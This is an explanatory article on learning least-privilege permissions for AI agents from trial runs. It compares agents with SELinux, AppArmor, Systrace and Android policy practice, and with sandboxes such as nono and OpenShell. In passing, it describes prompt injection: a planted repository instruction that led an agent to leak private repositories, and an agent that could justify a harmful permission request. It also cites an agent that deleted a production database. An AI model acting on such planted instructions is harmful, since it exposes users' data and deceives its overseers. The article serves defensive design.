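# Discovering least-privilege permissions for AI agents through trial and failure

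## Why an agent's permissions are found by trial

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools to complete a task. An agent asked to correct a page on a website may read files, run commands and call online services. Each of these actions needs a permission, and someone has to decide beforehand which permissions the agent will have. For fifty years, security engineers have had a rule for this, which is to grant only what the job needs. The rule is hard to apply to agents because nobody can say exactly what the job will need until the agent has done it. Many teams therefore work out the permissions by trial. They run the agent, see what it used and where it got stuck, and adjust the permissions.

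### Least privilege and the basic terms

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the hosting company Railway, Abdelwahab describes how an agent deleted a customer's production database using a token that carried "more access than the work required". The database has since been recovered.

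Applying the principle requires a way to count permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) treats a permission as an operation paired with the resource it acts on. Reading the documentation folder and writing to it are therefore two permissions, and writing to a neighbouring folder is a third. The table gives the other terms, with examples from an invented agent that maintains a software product's documentation site.

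| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task | The model that receives the request "correct the installation page" |
| Tool | A function or program that the agent can call to read or change something | The command that builds the site from its source files |
| Permission | The right to perform one kind of operation on one resource or set of resources | Writing to files in the documentation folder |
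| Policy | The full set of rules that says which actions an agent may take | A file that allows edits to the documentation and forbids edits to the product's code |
| Denial | An action that the policy blocked, or would have blocked under enforcement | The agent tries to download a package and the policy stops it |
| Breakage | A legitimate task that fails because the policy denied an action it needed | Without the package, the site does not build |
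| Over-grant | A permission in the policy that the agent's legitimate work does not need | The right to delete the whole repository |
| Under-grant | A permission that legitimate work needs and the policy lacks | No right to roll back a failed deployment |

A tool is something the agent can call, while a permission is something it is allowed to do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) separates the two, which matters because the same mail tool can send to a permitted recipient or a forbidden one. A denial is only sometimes a breakage, because the agent may have tried something the task did not need, or it may reach the same end another way.

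### Fixed programs and agents

Listing an ordinary program's permissions is tedious, but the information needed to do it exists. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with Android phone apps. A developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and selects its permissions from a list provided by the operating system's makers. Anyone who doubts a permission can analyse the code to check whether the app's stated function requires it.

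An agent has no such code to analyse. The user makes a request in ordinary language, and the model works out the steps. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, to say that the work is finished. The least-privilege policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and gives it no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy should no longer let the agent write anything. Even a policy that only lets it read that issue may turn out to be too narrow, because the agent may find that the issue depends on another one, which the user didn't mention, and reasonably decide to summarise both.

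The permissions an agent needs therefore depend on how it does a task as well as on the task itself. Zhou and Zhang point out that in conventional distributed systems, the programmers have already settled in code which component calls which. An agent decides this while running. They imagine an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It could process the records on the local machine, or it could fetch a broader dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. If both reports are good enough, the second plan may require all of its permissions even though the agent could have done the task without some of them.

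They put this in a short formula. Let $\Pi_q(g)$ be the plans that reach goal $g$ at quality $q$ or better, $A(\pi)$ the permissions that plan $\pi$ requires, and $G$ the permissions the agent currently holds. The agent should look for

$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G.$$

The permissions an agent needs depend on its plan, and the goal affects them only through that plan. Two adequate plans can require different sets of permissions, neither of which contains the other. For example, one plan might need access to sensitive local files, while the other needs to disclose information to an outside company. The task then has no single smallest set, and somebody has to choose which exposure they mind less.

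An agent doesn't always take the same route through the same task. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools in repeated runs scored 0.87 on average, and the arguments the models passed to those tools scored 0.69. For vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the scores fell to 0.79 and 0.52.

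Yagubyan found that the variation in arguments did little harm to the work, since much of it was in things like date formats and search wording. The variation may matter more for permissions, because an argument is often the part of a call that names the file, repository or host. The data cannot settle this, since the scores do not separate those arguments from harmless rephrasing. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and the tasks were short, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents.

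An agent's actions can vary more on longer tasks. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, had the coding agent Claude Code repeat each of 33 programming tasks ten times on each of two versions of the code. Among ten runs with the same prompt and code, the highest count of input tokens (the units of text a model reads) was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. The number of distinct files the agent opened varied even more. If a team had let the agent read only the files opened in one of the narrower runs, a broader run would have been denied access to at least one file, though the denial might not have broken the run.

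Runs of the same task tend to diverge early. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on a set of software repairs and found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to quite different solution strategies. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional work in business web applications, traces some of the divergence to choices as small as which application to open first. Its scores varied most on complex tasks that span several applications, where a permission policy also has the most to cover.

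Lowering the temperature does not eliminate this variation between runs. Temperature controls how freely a model departs from its most probable next word, and at 0 the model should hardly depart from it at all. But *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 113 of 980 web-development tasks, or 11.5%, flipped between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0. These figures measure outcomes rather than permissions, but if one run passes and the other fails, the agent evidently did something different.

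### Minimal for which tasks?

The 1975 definition does not specify how large "the job" is. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline where a reservation agent (a person, in this case) may make and cancel bookings, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for a flight. Each agent's permissions fit a role that covers many separate tasks, so on most days the boarding agent holds some permission that the task at hand does not require.

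*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a practical compromise by enterprises. Least privilege for each task was always the ideal, but no one could reissue a person's permissions every time they changed tasks. The paper argues that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents, because an agent's task arrives as text that software can read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets the same standard, limiting permissions to the minimum an agent needs for its current task and context, and adds that their scope should change as the task does.

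The two standards give very different policies. Write $N(t)$ for the permissions that task $t$ needs, taking the agent's plan as given. A policy for that task alone should equal $N(t)$. A policy that has to serve a whole range of tasks $T$ without changing must contain

$$\bigcup_{t \in T} N(t),$$

which is at least as large as any one $N(t)$ and usually larger. Parkinson and colleagues give a case with numbers. A coding assistant connects to GitHub, another code-hosting service, with a classic access token of broad scope. It can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. A summary of a single repository's open issues calls for just two of those tools, both limited to reading, and for access to no other repository. The user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which does require writing code, and the one after that may involve a different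 repository altogether.

A policy is therefore minimal only for a particular set of tasks. The same file can be minimal for a month of mixed maintenance but far too broad for a spelling correction. It can also stop being minimal without being edited, when the team stops doing one kind of task but leaves the permissions for it in place. This is one source of permission creep.

Setting permissions for one task at a time creates other difficulties. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that changing authority while programs run adds much complexity to a protection system. Someone or something must also work out each task's policy before the agent starts. Models that attempt this from the task description, without any trial, can withhold access that a task needs while granting access that it doesn't. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that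 frontier models made both errors on the AuthBench benchmark.

### Two forms of trial

A team that learns an agent's permissions from its runs can start with few permissions and add one each time a legitimate task fails. Or it can start with broad permissions, record what the agent does, and then restrict the policy to the recorded actions.

Official guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, supports the second form. It advises customers to grant only the permissions that specific tasks require, but accepts that they might begin with broad ones while they explore what their workloads use. AWS's *How do I grant least-privilege permissions in IAM?* divides this into phases, starting with a ready-made policy for a general job function and moving to a narrower one that a tool generates from recorded activity. The learning modes of the Linux security systems SELinux and AppArmor work similarly,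 logging violations without blocking them. The forms can also be mixed. *AgentBetta* (2026) describes an agent whose controller can request more authority when a task seems to need it, up to a limit set from outside, and can keep or reduce that authority based on evidence from the task.

Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a mechanism that grants access explicitly tends to fail by refusing access, which someone soon detects. A mechanism that lists exclusions tends to fail by allowing access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Much the same holds for the entries in an agent's policy. A missing permission causes a failure the first time a task depends on it, whereas an unnecessary permission produces no error message.

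Starting an agent with few permissions therefore reveals which ones are missing, but tasks fail along the way. Starting with broad permissions avoids those failures, but it gives the agent the most access when the team knows least about its behaviour. The record also includes everything the agent did, including detours, and as the two plans for the report showed, using a permission is weak evidence of needing it. Neither approach can reveal a permission that the agent never tried to use during the trial.

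### The documentation agent

The invented agent from the table of terms illustrates that last difficulty. It maintains a documentation site, and its legitimate work needs 12 permissions. Nine cover routine tasks such as reading the source files, editing pages and building the site. The agent needs the other three only when a build requires a new package, a release has files to upload, or a failed deployment has to be undone.

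| Permission | Number | How often a run needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine reading, editing and building | 9 | Nearly every run |
| Package-registry access | 1 | 1 run in 20 |
| Release upload | 1 | 1 run in 100 |
| Rollback of a failed deployment | 1 | 1 run in 400 |

The team that writes the agent's policy does not know these figures when it starts. It sees only the runs.

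## How SELinux and AppArmor learn profiles

Linux administrators were learning permissions from recorded program runs long before there were AI agents to confine. SELinux and AppArmor are security systems in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each blocks the programs it confines from doing anything its policy does not allow, even when they run as root, the account that can otherwise do almost anything. Writing a policy by hand is slow, so administrators usually run the program, log what the policy would have blocked, and use a tool to draft rules from the log.

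SELinux attaches a label to every process and every file, and its rules define which labels may act on which. AppArmor's rules mostly name file paths instead, and each confined program has its own policy, called a profile.

### From a denial to a rule in SELinux

An SELinux rule has the form `allow domain type:class permissions`. The domain labels the process, the type labels the resource, and the class is the kind of resource, such as a file or directory. SELinux has no single learning mode like AppArmor's, as Reshetova, Bonazzi and colleagues (2015) point out in *Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild*. Administrators get much the same effect by combining permissive mode with a separate tool, audit2allow. In permissive mode, SELinux checks every action against the policy and logs violations without blocking them.

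Red Hat's *Fixing Problems*, part of the manual for a commercial version of Linux, follows one denial from the log to a new rule. The program is certwatch, a utility that looks out for expiring security certificates. With some fields left out, the log entry is:

```
avc: denied { write } ... comm="certwatch" name="cache" ...
scontext=...certwatch_t... tcontext=...var_t... tclass=dir
```

Here certwatch, a process with the label `certwatch_t`, tried to write to a directory called cache, which has the label `var_t`. The write failed because SELinux was enforcing its policy. In permissive mode the entry would look much the same, but the accompanying record of the system call (the program's request to the kernel) would contain `success=yes` instead of `success=no`. The administrator then takes four steps.

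1. Run `audit2allow -w -a`, which reads the log and gives a reason for each denial. In this case the policy lacks an allow rule.
2. Run `audit2allow -a`, which prints the rule that would have let the write through: `allow certwatch_t var_t:dir write;`
3. Run `audit2allow -a -M mycertwatch`, which packages the rule as a module, a small addition to the existing policy.
4. Run `semodule -i mycertwatch.pp`, which loads the module.

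The program tried to write to one directory, but the new rule makes SELinux allow it to write to any directory labelled `var_t`. `var_t` is a general label for the part of the disk where Linux programs store data that changes.

Learning with enforcement switched on takes many rounds. CentOS's older guide *Minor Customizations of the Existing Policy* explains that each added rule lets the operation get one step further, and the next denial supplies the next rule. In a Red Hat example, the Apache web server tries to read a file with the wrong label. Under enforcement, SELinux stopped the server when it requested the file's status information, before it could try to read the file. In permissive mode, which suspends enforcement, the server continued to the read, and the log recorded that step too. A single permissive run can therefore collect a series of denials that would otherwise take several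 rounds to find.

SELinux's permissive mode used to apply to the whole machine. To write a policy for one new program, an administrator would draft a minimal policy and then suspend enforcement everywhere while that program ran. As Red Hat notes, this put the entire system at risk. Permissive domains removed the need for this by letting administrators suspend enforcement for a single domain. For example, the command `semanage permissive -a httpd_t` does so for Apache's domain.

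The log can still be incomplete. Programs and their libraries often try to get more access than they need, and standard SELinux policies contain "dontaudit" rules that keep the resulting denials, which are usually harmless, out of the log. If a hidden denial breaks the program, the administrator can turn off the dontaudit rules with `semodule -DB` and try again, but the log will then also include many denials that the policy should keep enforcing.

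### How AppArmor builds a profile

An AppArmor profile is a text file. The sample profile in Ubuntu's *AppArmor* guide is for ping, a program that checks whether another computer responds. This profile lets ping open raw network connections and read one configuration file, among other things. It includes three abstractions, which are shared sets of rules for common needs such as looking up names on a network.

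AppArmor's learning mode, also known as complain mode, works one profile at a time. SUSE's *Building profiles from the command line* demonstrates it on Apache. The administrator stops the server and runs `aa-genprof httpd2-prefork`. If Apache has no profile, `aa-genprof` creates a rough one from the libraries the program depends on. It then switches the profile to complain mode and marks the current place in the log. In another window, the administrator starts Apache and uses as many of its functions as possible. The administrator then presses S in the first window, and `aa-genprof` reads the log from the mark onwards and prompts for a decision on each access the profile does not cover. After making these decisions and reviewing the result, the administrator can switch the profile to enforce mode.

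The resulting profile depends heavily on how thoroughly someone exercises the program. Ubuntu recommends first writing a test plan that covers starting, stopping and reloading the program, as well as every command its control script supports. For servers that run continuously, SUSE describes a longer procedure in which profiles stay in complain mode for days or weeks, across machine restarts. The administrator periodically runs aa-logprof, which turns log entries into proposed rules, and each round should produce fewer new entries. SUSE says repeating these steps gives "optimal profiles". That seems overstated, since the same instructions let the administrator decide how much to exercise the program.

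For each access, aa-logprof may offer the exact path, a path with wildcards, or an abstraction. When Apache reads `/etc/group`, which lists user groups, SUSE recommends the abstraction for name services. This settles all later questions about name lookups, and if the machine's lookup method changes, one edit updates every profile. However, the abstraction also gives Apache permissions for accesses that don't appear in the log. An exact path can be too narrow. Apache also accessed `/var/run/nscd/dbSz9CTr`, and a rule for that exact name would probably be useless once the name changed, so the tool suggests `/var/run/nscd/*`.

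A wildcard can quickly widen a rule. In an example from Arch Linux's *aa-logprof* manual page, a program has read one image from a desktop theme. Each time the user presses G, *aa-logprof* replaces the end of the path with a broader pattern. A single asterisk matches the files in one folder, and a double asterisk also matches everything in the folders below it.

| Presses of G | Path in the rule | What the program may read |
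|---|---|---|
| 0 | `/usr/share/themes/foo/bar/baz.gif` | One image |
| 1 | `/usr/share/themes/foo/bar/*` | Every file in the same folder |
| 2 | `/usr/share/themes/foo/**` | Every file in the theme |
| 3 | `/usr/share/themes/**` | Every file in every theme |

When the administrator accepts the last of these, aa-logprof deletes any narrower rules that it covers, which makes the profile shorter but more permissive. The tool also preselects the shortest wildcard when it has any to suggest, and its default answer for events logged in complain mode is to allow them. An administrator who keeps accepting the defaults will therefore tend to end up with broad rules.

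A broad rule is sometimes the right one. SUSE's example is a file server that has read a picture called `y2k.jpg`. Because the server's job is to hand out files, SUSE suggests allowing it to read every picture in the folder, or even every file in the directory tree. It advises more caution with wildcards in rules that allow writing. Permission to start another program needs even more care. For example, a mail client may open long messages in `less`, a program for scrolling through text, and `less` can start `rpm`, which installs software. SUSE recommends running `less` under the mail client's own profile and leaving `rpm` out of that profile. The log records that the client started `less`, but the administrator has to know what else `less` can do.

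### When the proposed rule is the wrong fix

audit2allow starts from a denied action and prints a rule that might have permitted it. Whether the program should have been doing that in the first place is a separate question, and the answer is often outside the log.

In Red Hat's Apache example, the file was in the web server's directory but carried the label for files shared through Samba, a file-sharing service. The diagnostic tool sealert ranked three possible fixes by confidence score: restoring the file's default label (92.2), marking the file as public content (7.83), and generating an allow rule with audit2allow (1.41). The allow rule would also have ended the denial, but it would have applied to every file labelled for Samba sharing. Red Hat tells administrators to look first for labelling problems, then for changes in the program's configuration, and to use audit2allow only if neither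 explains the denial. It warns that even then the resulting module "may allow more access than required".

The CentOS guide works through a larger case, a logging program called syslog-ng with a custom configuration. Running audit2allow on its denials produced 11 rules. Two of them let the program create, change and delete files with the general label for `/usr`, where Linux keeps much of its installed software. The program only needed somewhere to put its logs, and giving the log directory the proper label for log files made both rules unnecessary. The two rules would also have stopped the denials, so a test that checked only whether logging worked would have passed either way.

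In the manual page for *audit2allow*, Srivastava and Walsh (2010) warn against "blindly implementing the sometimes broad changes" that the tool recommends. They write that it's often better to define a new domain or type that fits the program more closely. When a denial doesn't stop the program from working, they suggest silencing the log entry and leaving the access blocked. O'Reilly's *Using Audit2allow* adds that the tool takes the existing labels as given, so it doesn't help create the new domain. One of that book's technical reviewers called audit2allow "evil", mostly because people misuse it.

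A denied action may also have come from an attacker. O'Reilly points out that the generated rules will authorise any prohibited operation someone has tried. Complain mode carries the same risk, and it also lets the attempt succeed during learning. Arch Linux's *AppArmor* manual page says that complain mode provides only auditing, not security, and should not be used in a hostile environment, because bad behaviour may end up in the profile as though the program needed it. Explicit deny rules already in the profile still block access in complain mode, so an administrator can put the most sensitive resources off limits before learning starts.

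### What happened to learned policies in practice

*Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) describes Systrace, a related tool that works at the level of system calls. During a training run, Systrace adds a rule for every call that the policy does not already cover. Provos wanted policies that allow only the actions a program needs for its intended function, but he acknowledged that training alone might not produce them. Training relies on the program containing no malicious code and handling only harmless data, and it misses any code that the run doesn't reach. It also records names that will never recur. For example, a rule for the temporary file `/tmp/confJ31A69` has to be changed to `/tmp/conf*` to work on the next run. For code that training missed, Systrace could prompt the user about each new action.

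An internet company, monkey.org, used Systrace to confine more than 200 users, with separate policies for about 250 applications. On average, a policy allowed 71 system calls, on systems that typically support several hundred. That greatly reduces what an attacker could do with a hijacked program, though some of the 71 may be calls the program made but didn't need. Over two months, the company's log grew by about 350,000 entries for 142 users, which gives an idea of how much there was to read. The entries included every program start and network connection as well as denials, so they are a poor measure of how often the policies broke programs.

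Android phones, which use a version of SELinux called SEAndroid, provide much more evidence. Google maintains a base policy, and phone makers add rules for their own hardware and software. Only some of these rules come from logs, but *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (Im, Chen and Wallach, 2018) describes it as common practice for developers to pull denials from the log with tools like audit2allow and write rules to allow them.

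Im and colleagues examined 16,100 changes to Google's policy between 2012 and 2018. They counted both the rules and what the rules allowed, in units of one operation by one type of process on one type of resource. The two counts could move in opposite directions. In a change titled "Make all domains unconfined", the number of rules fell from 1,000 to 200 while the number of permitted operations rose from 214,000 to 2,315,000. The engineer wrote that this would prevent denials and that Google would tighten the rules over time. Google did so over about a year and a half, adding focused rules for particular programs and removing large parts of the general permission. By Android 6.0 the unconfined domain was out of use. Starting broad and narrowing later worked here, with steady effort from a large company. But the policy as a whole kept growing, and by the end of the period 23 separate rules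 granted the same operation. An engineer who wanted to withdraw it would have had to find and change all 23.

The phone makers had less time and less experience. From Android 5.0 onwards, every process had to run under an enforced policy. Reshetova and colleagues compared the policies of eight phones from that generation with Google's. The last column of the table shows the number of allow rules per type, and a high figure may indicate an overly permissive policy.

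| Policy | Allow rules | Allow rules per type |
|---|---|---|
| Google's base policy | 4,096 | 12.0 |
| Intel | 4,748 | 12.1 |
| LG Nexus 5 | 4,972 | 12.0 |
| HTC M7 | 7,587 | 12.2 |
| Motorola G | 8,753 | 14.8 |
| Sony Xperia | 9,308 | 11.7 |
| Intex Aqua | 9,824 | 10.9 |
| Samsung S6 | 14,412 | 13.1 |
| LG G3 | 15,921 | 18.7 |

Reshetova and colleagues suspected that the high ratios for the Motorola G and the LG G3 came from generating rules automatically from logs. They also found that the makers relied heavily on default labels, which files get when nobody has chosen a better one. Google's policy had 42 rules for the default label on system data, and Samsung's had 204. One would expect this from audit2allow, which writes rules for whatever label a file already has. Because unrelated files share a default label, a program that needs one of them gets access to the others. Some rules seemed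 to have no use. One allowed access to a debugging interface for the graphics chip, although that interface is switched off in the phones people buy. Reshetova and colleagues thought such rules might be products of audit2allow or leftovers from tests. Their evidence was the pattern of the rules, since they had no record of how the makers had written them.

The problem persisted six years later, on a larger scale. In *SEPAL*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) collected 595,236 customised rules from 774 Android system images by 72 manufacturers. They trained a classifier on Google's own rules, which specify both what is allowed and what must never be allowed, to find manufacturers' rules that looked risky or unnecessary. It flagged 7,111 distinct rules. Counted as single permissions, these made up more than 12% of what the manufacturers had added. The share rose from around 8% in Android 7 to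 about 18% in Android 9. The causes they identified included leftover debugging rules and obsolete rules.

A classifier like this measures how far a manufacturer's rules differ from Google's usual ones, and the manufacturer may have good reasons for the difference. But some of the flagged rules were dangerous. Yu and colleagues used such rules to take control of a phone's screen-lock password and to communicate with the camera without asking for permission. They reported problems to seven manufacturers, and four confirmed them.

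Wang, Enck and colleagues (2015) tried to make learning from logs safer with *EASEAndroid*, which analysed 1.3 million audit logs from Samsung devices in use. The system starts with a small set of accesses that analysts have already classified as harmless or malicious. It then classifies each new kind of access by whether known good or bad programs do the same thing, how close the access is to an existing rule that allows or forbids something, and which known accesses tend to appear within ten minutes of it. It adds the new classifications to the set and repeats the process until it learns nothing more.

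According to Wang's dissertation, *Automatic Generation, Refinement and Analysis of Security Policies* (2016), the system classified 2,518 new kinds of access, 336 as harmless and 2,182 as malicious. A tool that allowed everything in the log would have authorised all of them. The proportion of malicious accesses is probably much higher than in an ordinary trial, because the logs came from phones in use with a policy already in place, and attacks are among the things such a policy blocks. The result still shows how badly audit2allow could go wrong on an unscreened log. The harmless accesses led to 51 new rules, which were consistent with those human analysts had added.

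The dissertation also describes using tests to check existing rules. A system called SPOKE ran 665 functional tests on a set of security features from a major Android manufacturer and recorded which accesses each feature needed. It then found 320 rules that none of the recorded accesses could justify. A rule can fail this check simply because the tests were incomplete, but the manufacturer's policy engineers confirmed these findings.

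### Programs and agents as things to profile

Much of this experience applies to AI agents. A team can suspend enforcement for one agent and leave it on for everything else, as with permissive domains, and it can keep a few explicit prohibitions while the agent is learning. It can also look for a better fix before accepting a proposed rule. Suppose a wrong setting makes the documentation agent build the site in another project's folder. A tool like audit2allow would propose permission to write there, but the team only needs to correct the setting. Permission to start the agent's shell raises the same question as the mail client's use of `less`, because the shell runs whatever command the agent types and so may bring many other permissions with it.

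Provos's assumption that the data is harmless is harder to satisfy with an agent. Data can usually take over an ordinary program only if the program has a flaw, but an agent is built to act on text, and a web page or bug report may contain instructions to do something the agent's user never asked for. If the agent follows them during a trial, the resulting actions go into the log along with the legitimate ones.

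The biggest difference is that a program's code stays fixed between updates. All its paths, however many, are in the code before the trial begins, and a tester can work through its commands one by one. Several rounds of testing with no new log entries are reasonable evidence that the profile covers the program's normal use. The same result is weaker evidence for an agent, because its next run of the same task may open many more files, as happened in Trivedi and Schmitt's repeated runs. The documentation team could stage a failed deployment to learn what the agent needs to recover from one. The agent might use the rollback command in that run, but in the next it might undo the edit and republish the site, which takes other permissions.

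Provos wrote that an action outside an established policy might indicate either code that had never run before or a break-in. With a well-tested program, the first explanation becomes less likely over time, so a denial becomes a useful alarm. An agent can keep producing new, legitimate plans, so its denials after the trial are harder to interpret.

Profiles for programs are also easy to share. Ubuntu can distribute a profile for ping because ping does the same job on every machine, though Ubuntu still ships its less mature profiles in complain mode. Two teams may use the same agent software for entirely different work, so a shared profile would have to cover everything either team does. A new model or a rewritten prompt could also make the profile out of date, even if the rest of the software stayed the same.

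Finally, enforcement can change what an agent does. When SELinux blocks a program, the program follows the error handling its programmers wrote, which may be to stop. An agent can read the error message and try another way. Complain mode seldom shows this, because it blocks only what an explicit deny rule covers. If an agent downloads a package during the trial, the log will show the download but not whether the agent could have used a package already on the machine. The team can find out by repeating the task with the download blocked. It would need several runs, because an agent that finds the alternative once may not find it every time.

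## Setting up the trial for an agent

An agent uses tools, web services and accounts as well as files, so a team writing rules for it has more choice about what to control than an administrator using SELinux or AppArmor does. The team has to choose before the trial, because the log must record whatever the rules will refer to. For example, a list of opened files doesn't help the team decide which web requests to allow.

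### What a rule controls

The table gives six possibilities for the documentation agent. Each example allows something the agent needs, but it also lets other things through.

| What the rule controls | Example | What else gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | The agent may run `gh`, GitHub's command-line program | Every `gh` command, including the one that deletes a repository |
| A tool's arguments | The agent may run only `gh issue list` and `gh issue view` | Issues in any other repository its credentials cover |
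| A file path | The agent may read the documentation folder | Any password someone has left in that folder |
| A network host, method and path | The agent may send GET requests, which normally only read, for one repository's issues at `api.github.com` | Every issue in that repository, relevant or not |
| A cloud action | The agent may upload files to the storage behind the site | Overwriting any page on the live site |
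| An account scope | The agent holds a token that can only read one repository | Everything in that repository that the token covers |

A policy can combine several of these. nolabs' *nono* is an open-source sandbox, a program that runs an agent in a restricted environment. One of its example policies lets the agent run `gh` only with arguments that begin with `issue list` or `issue view`. `gh` can read files in the current folder, and it can use its GitHub token only for GET requests about one repository's issues. If the agent tried to view an issue in another repository, the command would satisfy the rule on arguments, but the network rule would block the request because its path would be wrong.

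Account scopes are easy to set too broadly, because one token often serves many tasks. In the GitHub example from Parkinson and colleagues, the agent needs only to summarize one repository's issues, but the classic token's `repo` scope allows far more than that. A rule that allowed only the two tools needed for the summary would stop the agent from writing, but the agent could still read issues in all of the user's private repositories, because the token covers them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A newer, fine-grained token, limited to reading the one repository, would have prevented the attack.

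*Sandboxing AI Sessions*, a guide from the Swiss cloud company VSHN, includes the nono policy that VSHN gives its staff for running Claude Code. The policy lists the folders and about 150 network hosts that the agent can use. VSHN wants the host list to stop the agent from sending credentials out, but one entry, `*.amazonaws.com`, covers storage that anyone can rent from Amazon, including an attacker. VSHN limits account access much more tightly, telling staff to create a GitHub token that can only read the repositories they work on, so that the agent can't change anything there on their behalf.

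### Why the check sits outside the model

A policy written into the agent's prompt depends on the model to apply it, and a mistake or a planted instruction could make the model ignore it. For this reason, Parkinson and colleagues treat the model and everything it reads as potentially adversarial. They rely on parts of the system that the model does not control, such as the component that issues credentials and the service's own access checks. They also assume a log that components can add to but not alter. A trial needs such a log too, since a team can't learn much from a record that the agent could have edited.

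The right place for a check depends on what the rule controls. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) explains that nono restricts a process using operating-system features, Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. These limits last as long as the process runs, so the agent can't lift them partway through. The operating system can check which file a process opens, but it can't normally read the path inside an encrypted web request. For rules about web requests, nono uses a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards approved requests. The proxy also holds the real password or token and adds it to the request, so the tool inside the sandbox has only a stand-in.

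None of this corrects a policy that grants too much access. Help Net Security points out that an agent with excessive permissions still has them inside a container. The trial has to determine which permissions the agent should have.

### A trial that starts closed

A closed trial starts with few permissions and enforcement switched on. NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source system that runs each agent in its own sandbox, supports this with a feature called policy advisor. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* includes an example that would suit the documentation agent, in which `gh` needs to update files in a repository's `docs` folder. The process has six steps.

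1. `gh` sends the request. No rule in the policy allows it, so OpenShell blocks it.
2. OpenShell replies with a structured denial. This is a web error with the code 403 ("forbidden") and separate fields for the host, port, program, method and path, the missing rule, and what to do next.
3. The agent reads a file of instructions that OpenShell has placed in the sandbox. It looks up the current policy and, if it wants, the latest denials.
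4. The agent drafts a rule and submits it to `policy.local`, an address that exists only inside the sandbox.
5. OpenShell's gateway, which manages the sandboxes, stores the draft as pending.
6. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the draft while the agent waits.

If the developer approves, OpenShell loads the new rule into the running sandbox, and the agent can retry the request once. If the developer rejects the draft, the agent receives the reason, such as "Scope this to docs/ paths only" in NVIDIA's example, and can use it to write a narrower rule.

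OpenShell can also draft rules without the agent. It collects denials and groups them by host, port and program. If it has samples of the requests, it can propose a rule for particular methods and paths. Otherwise, it proposes access to the whole host and port. The agent's draft is usually narrower because it copies the exact method and path from the structured denial. It also includes a reason, which the developer may need because a group of denials from `gh` doesn't show what `gh` was being used for.

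The agent argues for its own permissions, so one that has picked up a planted instruction could give a sensible reason for a harmful request. NVIDIA therefore tells developers to base their approval on the rule itself and treats the agent's reason as supporting context. In the `docs` example, the stated purpose is to update the documentation, and the rule lets `gh` write to any path below `docs`. The developer has to decide whether that access is acceptable. They can check the request against the grouped denials, which OpenShell records regardless of what the agent writes in its draft.

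Policy advisor has several gaps, and a team should know about them before relying on it.

- It is off by default. NVIDIA recommends turning it on before creating the sandbox, so that even the first denial includes the instructions.
- OpenShell sends structured denials only for web traffic that it can inspect and that follows the common REST style, in which the method and path identify the operation. The agent can't propose rules for individual operations in GraphQL, a style in which requests to read and to change data usually go to the same path.
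- Approving a host is not enough if its name leads to a private network address. A developer must also add that address by hand.
- The proposals cover only network access. In NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running agents in OpenShell, file restrictions are fixed when the sandbox starts, according to NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026). If the trial reveals that a file permission is missing, the team has to create a new sandbox.

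NemoClaw also lets an operator approve blocked requests from a terminal screen. NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* says these approvals last only until the sandbox stops. That limit is sensible for an experiment, but the team has to copy any approvals it wants to keep into the policy file. OpenShell is changing quickly. Agent Security Index's directory entry, *NVIDIA OpenShell*, lists version 0.1.7, released on 3 November 2026, which changed the audit log format in a way that could break a team's own log-reading tools.

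### Tracing an unrestricted run with nono

In an open trial, the agent works freely, and a tool then drafts the policy from what it did. In nono, the command `nono learn` does this. It first warns that the program will run "WITHOUT any sandbox restrictions" and asks the user to confirm. It then traces the program and its child processes, lists the files and network connections they used, and offers to save the result as a profile, nono's name for a policy file.

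On Linux, nono traces system calls, as Systrace did in training. According to its code, version 0.54 traces a fixed list of 15 calls. The list includes `unlink`, which deletes a file, but not `unlinkat`, which the standard Linux `rm` command uses instead. If the agent's only change to a folder is to delete something with `rm`, the profile may lack the permission to do it again.

The trace can also lead to permissions that are too broad. nono works out the file rules after the run, so if the agent created a temporary file and deleted it, nono can no longer find it and proposes write access to the whole folder instead.

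Network access is the weakest part. On macOS, nono checks for connections once a second, so it can miss a very short one. On both systems, the summary lists the addresses the agent contacted, but the saved profile has no rules for individual hosts. A new profile blocks all network access if the trace found no network activity, and otherwise leaves the network open. The trace doesn't record HTTP methods or paths, so reading an issue and deleting a repository would both appear as connections to GitHub.

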